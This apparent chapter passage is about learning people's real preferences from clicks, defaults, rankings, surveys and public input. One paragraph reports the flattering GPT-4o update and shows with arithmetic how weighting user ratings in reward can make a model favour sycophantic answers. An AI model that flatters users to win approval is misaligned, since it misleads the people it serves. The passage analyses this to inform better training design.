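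The same correction works for ratings, which people mostly give to things they like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compared two sets of predicted film ratings, using partly simulated data. One set wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other to some four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. In the ratings that users had volunteered, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked much better. Few users had rated the one-star films, so mistakes about them rarely showed up in the data. Weighted estimates closely matched the true errors.

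They also tested the method on real song ratings, where they could compare the ratings people volunteered with a small sample of ratings for randomly assigned songs. If half of the assigned songs get one star but only a tenth of the volunteered ratings do, people volunteer one-star ratings at a fifth of the average rate, so each should get five times the average weight. Weighting reduced the mean squared error on randomly assigned songs from 1.891 to 0.989. It helped less with coat ratings, where the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093.

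Weighting can't help with people who had no chance of seeing an item. If the news site shows Y only to cyclists, their clicks can't be used to infer what other visitors would do. *PUID* (2026) notes that weighting also fails when something unrecorded affects both what people see and how they respond. For example, a friend's recommendation may lead someone to an article and also make them more likely to enjoy it.

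Setting the propensities remains a major challenge, according to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025). Without other information, researchers often estimate an item's propensity by dividing its clicks by those of the most popular item. That gives X a propensity of 1 and Y a propensity of 50/270, and both weighted totals come to 270. Every item would tie, because the method divides each item's clicks by a number proportional to those same clicks. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) reports that such estimates are systematically too low for unpopular items, which does more harm than overestimating.

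Even with perfect propensities, we only learn what people would click on if they saw everything equally often. Joachims and colleagues proved that random mistaken clicks don't change which ranking comes out best, given enough data. But they assumed that people who look at a result are more likely to click if it is relevant. A misleading headline can break this assumption, and it may be the reason half of Y's visitors clicked.

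### Changing the circumstances

A designer can also vary the circumstances at random and see which choices persist. Hansen and colleagues did this at the Danish conferences, where switching the default lunch raised the vegetarian share from 6% to 87%. If nobody chose a lunch just to go against the default, about 6% would have eaten the vegetarian lunch either way and about 13% would have eaten the non-vegetarian one either way. The other 81% would have eaten whichever was the default.

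On this reading, the experiment shows the preferences of only about one guest in five, and those guests preferred the non-vegetarian lunch by about two to one. The others may have had no preference, or one too weak for them to bother filling in a line on a form. The earlier estimate of 40% for a neutral form relied on a different assumption about how the default works.

Availability can vary in the same way. A caterer could offer soup on randomly chosen days and see who still orders salad. Such experiments give some people a worse menu or worse search results. Joachims and colleagues limited this by changing the order of results for only a week.

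The caterer could vary delay by asking some staff to order at noon and others a week ahead. If many more people choose salad when they order ahead, the noon orders probably reflect a temptation that some staff would rather resist. But the experiment doesn't show whether the noon order or the advance order deserves more weight. The same problem arises with the woman who planned to go to the gym and stayed home.

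A strong habit can also survive a change of default or menu, so a choice that persists isn't necessarily a preference. To tell habit from preference, the caterer would need a devaluation test, such as making the pizza much worse and checking whether people still choose it.

### Marking the good examples

Someone can also tell the learner which of its examples are good. Brown and colleagues introduced a method for this, called T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Suppose a driver's log contains 90 trips with four wrong turns, nine with two and one with one. A machine that copied the driver would usually make four wrong turns. With T-REX, somebody ranks the trips, and the learner looks for rewards that add up to more for the better trip in each pair. If *R* is a trip's total reward, training maximizes the average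 of

ln { exp(*R*(better trip)) / [exp(*R*(better trip)) + exp(*R*(worse trip))] }.

This applies the Boltzmann model to judgments about trips rather than to the driver's choice of trips. The learner can infer that fewer wrong turns are better and aim for none, even though every trip in the log has at least one.

In tests on Atari video games, T-REX did better than the demonstrations it learned from, and it still worked when the ranking contained modest errors. *TROFI* (2025), which builds on T-REX, needs rankings for only some of the demonstrations. The learner can still extrapolate from the wrong feature. If the trips with fewer wrong turns were also longer, it might learn that long trips are good. Brown and colleagues also got rankings automatically by watching a program improve at a game and treating its later attempts as better. That would be a bad assumption about a commuter, because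 his hundredth trip may be more habitual than his first without being any better.

Estimating each driver's skill takes less work than ranking every trip. One way to estimate it is to give each driver a separate λ, the looseness of choice. In the earlier example, where a commuter values either the bridge or the tunnel more by 1, a bridge trip by a careful driver with λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds in favor of the bridge by *e*², or about 7.4. A bridge trip by a careless driver with λ = 2 multiplies them by only *e*^0.5, or about 1.6. One trip by the careful driver therefore gives as much evidence as four by the careless one, if both make a new decision each time.

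To estimate λ, the learner needs some choices where it already knows the better option, such as whether drivers avoid a blocked road. Otherwise it might judge skill by how often drivers agree. It would then rate ten drivers who copied the same bad route from each other as skilled and the one who knew a better route as careless.

Developers can mark which text people would approve of before a language model learns from it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a reward model to score the training text and trained language models to predict text given its score. They could then ask the models for high-scoring text. This reduced undesirable output, such as offensive comments, by up to a factor of ten, and the models did as well on other tasks as models with standard pretraining. A later summary of this work, *Aligning language models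 with human preferences* (2024), reports that the method generally did better than the alternatives, with two exceptions. Filtering the text gave better results on a coding test, and a method that penalizes bad text directly was more robust to attempts to provoke toxic output.

Tagging doesn't remove the influence of frequency. By Bayes' rule,

ln P(text | approved) = ln P(text) + ln P(approved | text) + constant,

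so approval is added to log frequency, as value is in the base-rate formula. Suppose 700 passages end with a wrapper on the ground and 300 with it in the bin, and the scorer approves 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second. The bin then accounts for 270 of 340 approved passages, or 79%. But if 990 passages end on the ground and only 10 in the bin, the bin accounts for just 9 of 108, or 8%. When a behavior is common enough, a scorer's mistakes can make it the most common one even in the approved text.

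Later versions focus on harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special warning marker throughout passages that a scorer classified as unsafe, with the markers amounting to 5% of the passage's length. When the trained model writes, a search procedure discourages continuations likely to lead to the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when in pretraining markers like these and example refusals first appear.

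The marker covers much less than endorsement does, because it flags only unsafe text. A passage about a man who eats pizza every day and regrets it would get no marker. The scorer also needs a rule for passages that describe a crime in order to condemn it. If it marks everything that mentions the crime, the model will learn to avoid condemning the crime as well.

### The surprisingly popular answer

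People often know something about how common an opinion is, and a learner can use this knowledge too. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to answer a question and to predict how others would answer it. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state. People who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected to be in the minority, while those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore too high, which made the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

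Prelec and colleagues used a simplified version of this question, and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), to show that votes and confidence may not be enough. Everyone in the example reasons perfectly from what they know:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
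| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

A learner that saw only the first three rows would have to give both questions the same answer. Only the predictions distinguish them.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The rule helps partly because a vote counts a shared assumption once for every person who holds it. For example, people know that most art is cheap, so they guess low when they don't recognize a piece. When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time.

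Whether the rule would work for values seems to depend on whether some people know something the others don't. The rule relies on the correct answer being more popular than it would be if it were wrong. This makes sense for state capitals, because some people have learned the fact. It might also make sense for whether most people would prefer the salad after trying it, because some people have tried it. But if people are only reporting their own tastes, a preference can be more common than expected and still belong to a minority.

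Suppose 95% of people in Huck Finn's town said that runaways should be returned, and people predicted, on average, that 99% would say so. The rule would pick the view of the other 5%, who were right. But it would also pick the view of a hidden minority who approved of cruelty, if people underestimated that minority's size. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for disputes that nobody can check, including judgments of artistic merit, but they tested it only on questions with known answers, and their art questions were about prices rather than merit.

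For values, it therefore seems safer to treat the gap between actual and predicted opinion as evidence that people misjudge each other. This approach would have helped with the Americans who underestimated how many others wanted less harmful content online.

### Asking people

Surveys can add what clicks leave out. Suppose the news site asks a random sample of readers the next day whether they were glad they had clicked, and 90% of X's readers say yes, compared with 40% of Y's:

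| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 270 | 50 |
| Clicks per showing | 30% | 50% |
| Readers who were glad they had clicked | 90% | 40% |
| Showings that led to a click the reader was glad of | 27% | 20% |

X is ahead again, but for a better reason. The site can't survey everyone, so it could fit a model that predicts survey answers from behavior, such as reading to the end, and apply it to all visitors. Satisfied readers may be more likely to reply, in which case the survey answers need propensity weights too. The site also has to keep running the survey, because the relationship between behavior and answers can change. For example, once the site rewards articles that people finish, writers may put the main point in the last line. The answers are still stated preferences, with the weaknesses those have.

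The weight each signal gets can matter as much as which signals a developer includes. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it trains models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written principles and liked by users. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain one on the other signals combined, but three points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.2 points (−0.8 + 0.6). If they have 30%, it wins by 0.2 (−0.7 + 0.9), even though most of the weight is still on signals that count against flattery. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

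A developer could also ask the person again after they have seen the consequences. It should pick the conversations to revisit at random instead of waiting for complaints, and tell the person anything important they still don't know. Such reviews are slow and expensive, so they work better as a check on cheaper signals than as a replacement for them.

### Public input and written principles

Developers can also ask people how a system should behave in general. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on principles from members of the public. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. However, lower bias doesn't show that the public would endorse the model's answers.

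OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts, and a language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time, with more disagreement over political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. It had already learned from human preference data, which may have raised the agreement. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposed changes and rejected or postponed others. It acknowledges that participants judged answers without weighing competing principles, and that they need more time to deliberate. Many of their rankings therefore don't count as endorsement as defined here.

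Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the same study to find out why people preferred some answers. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In one scoring method, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^¼.

A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts only twice as much as one rated equally well by a single person, so popularity matters much less than in a vote. In a follow-up test with new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, which is better than chance but leaves plenty of disagreement. Some criteria also conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include religious context and another wanted it left out unless the user asked. A shorter version of the dataset keeps only a few highly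 rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published principles that reject engagement as a goal in itself. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. A person who wants to learn and one who doesn't could send identical requests, so counting requests would not distinguish them. They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses, according to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic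 Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimizing answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI revises the Spec in response to public feedback and problems it finds in use, and has released tests that compare its models' behavior with the Spec. These documents describe what the companies intend, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described.
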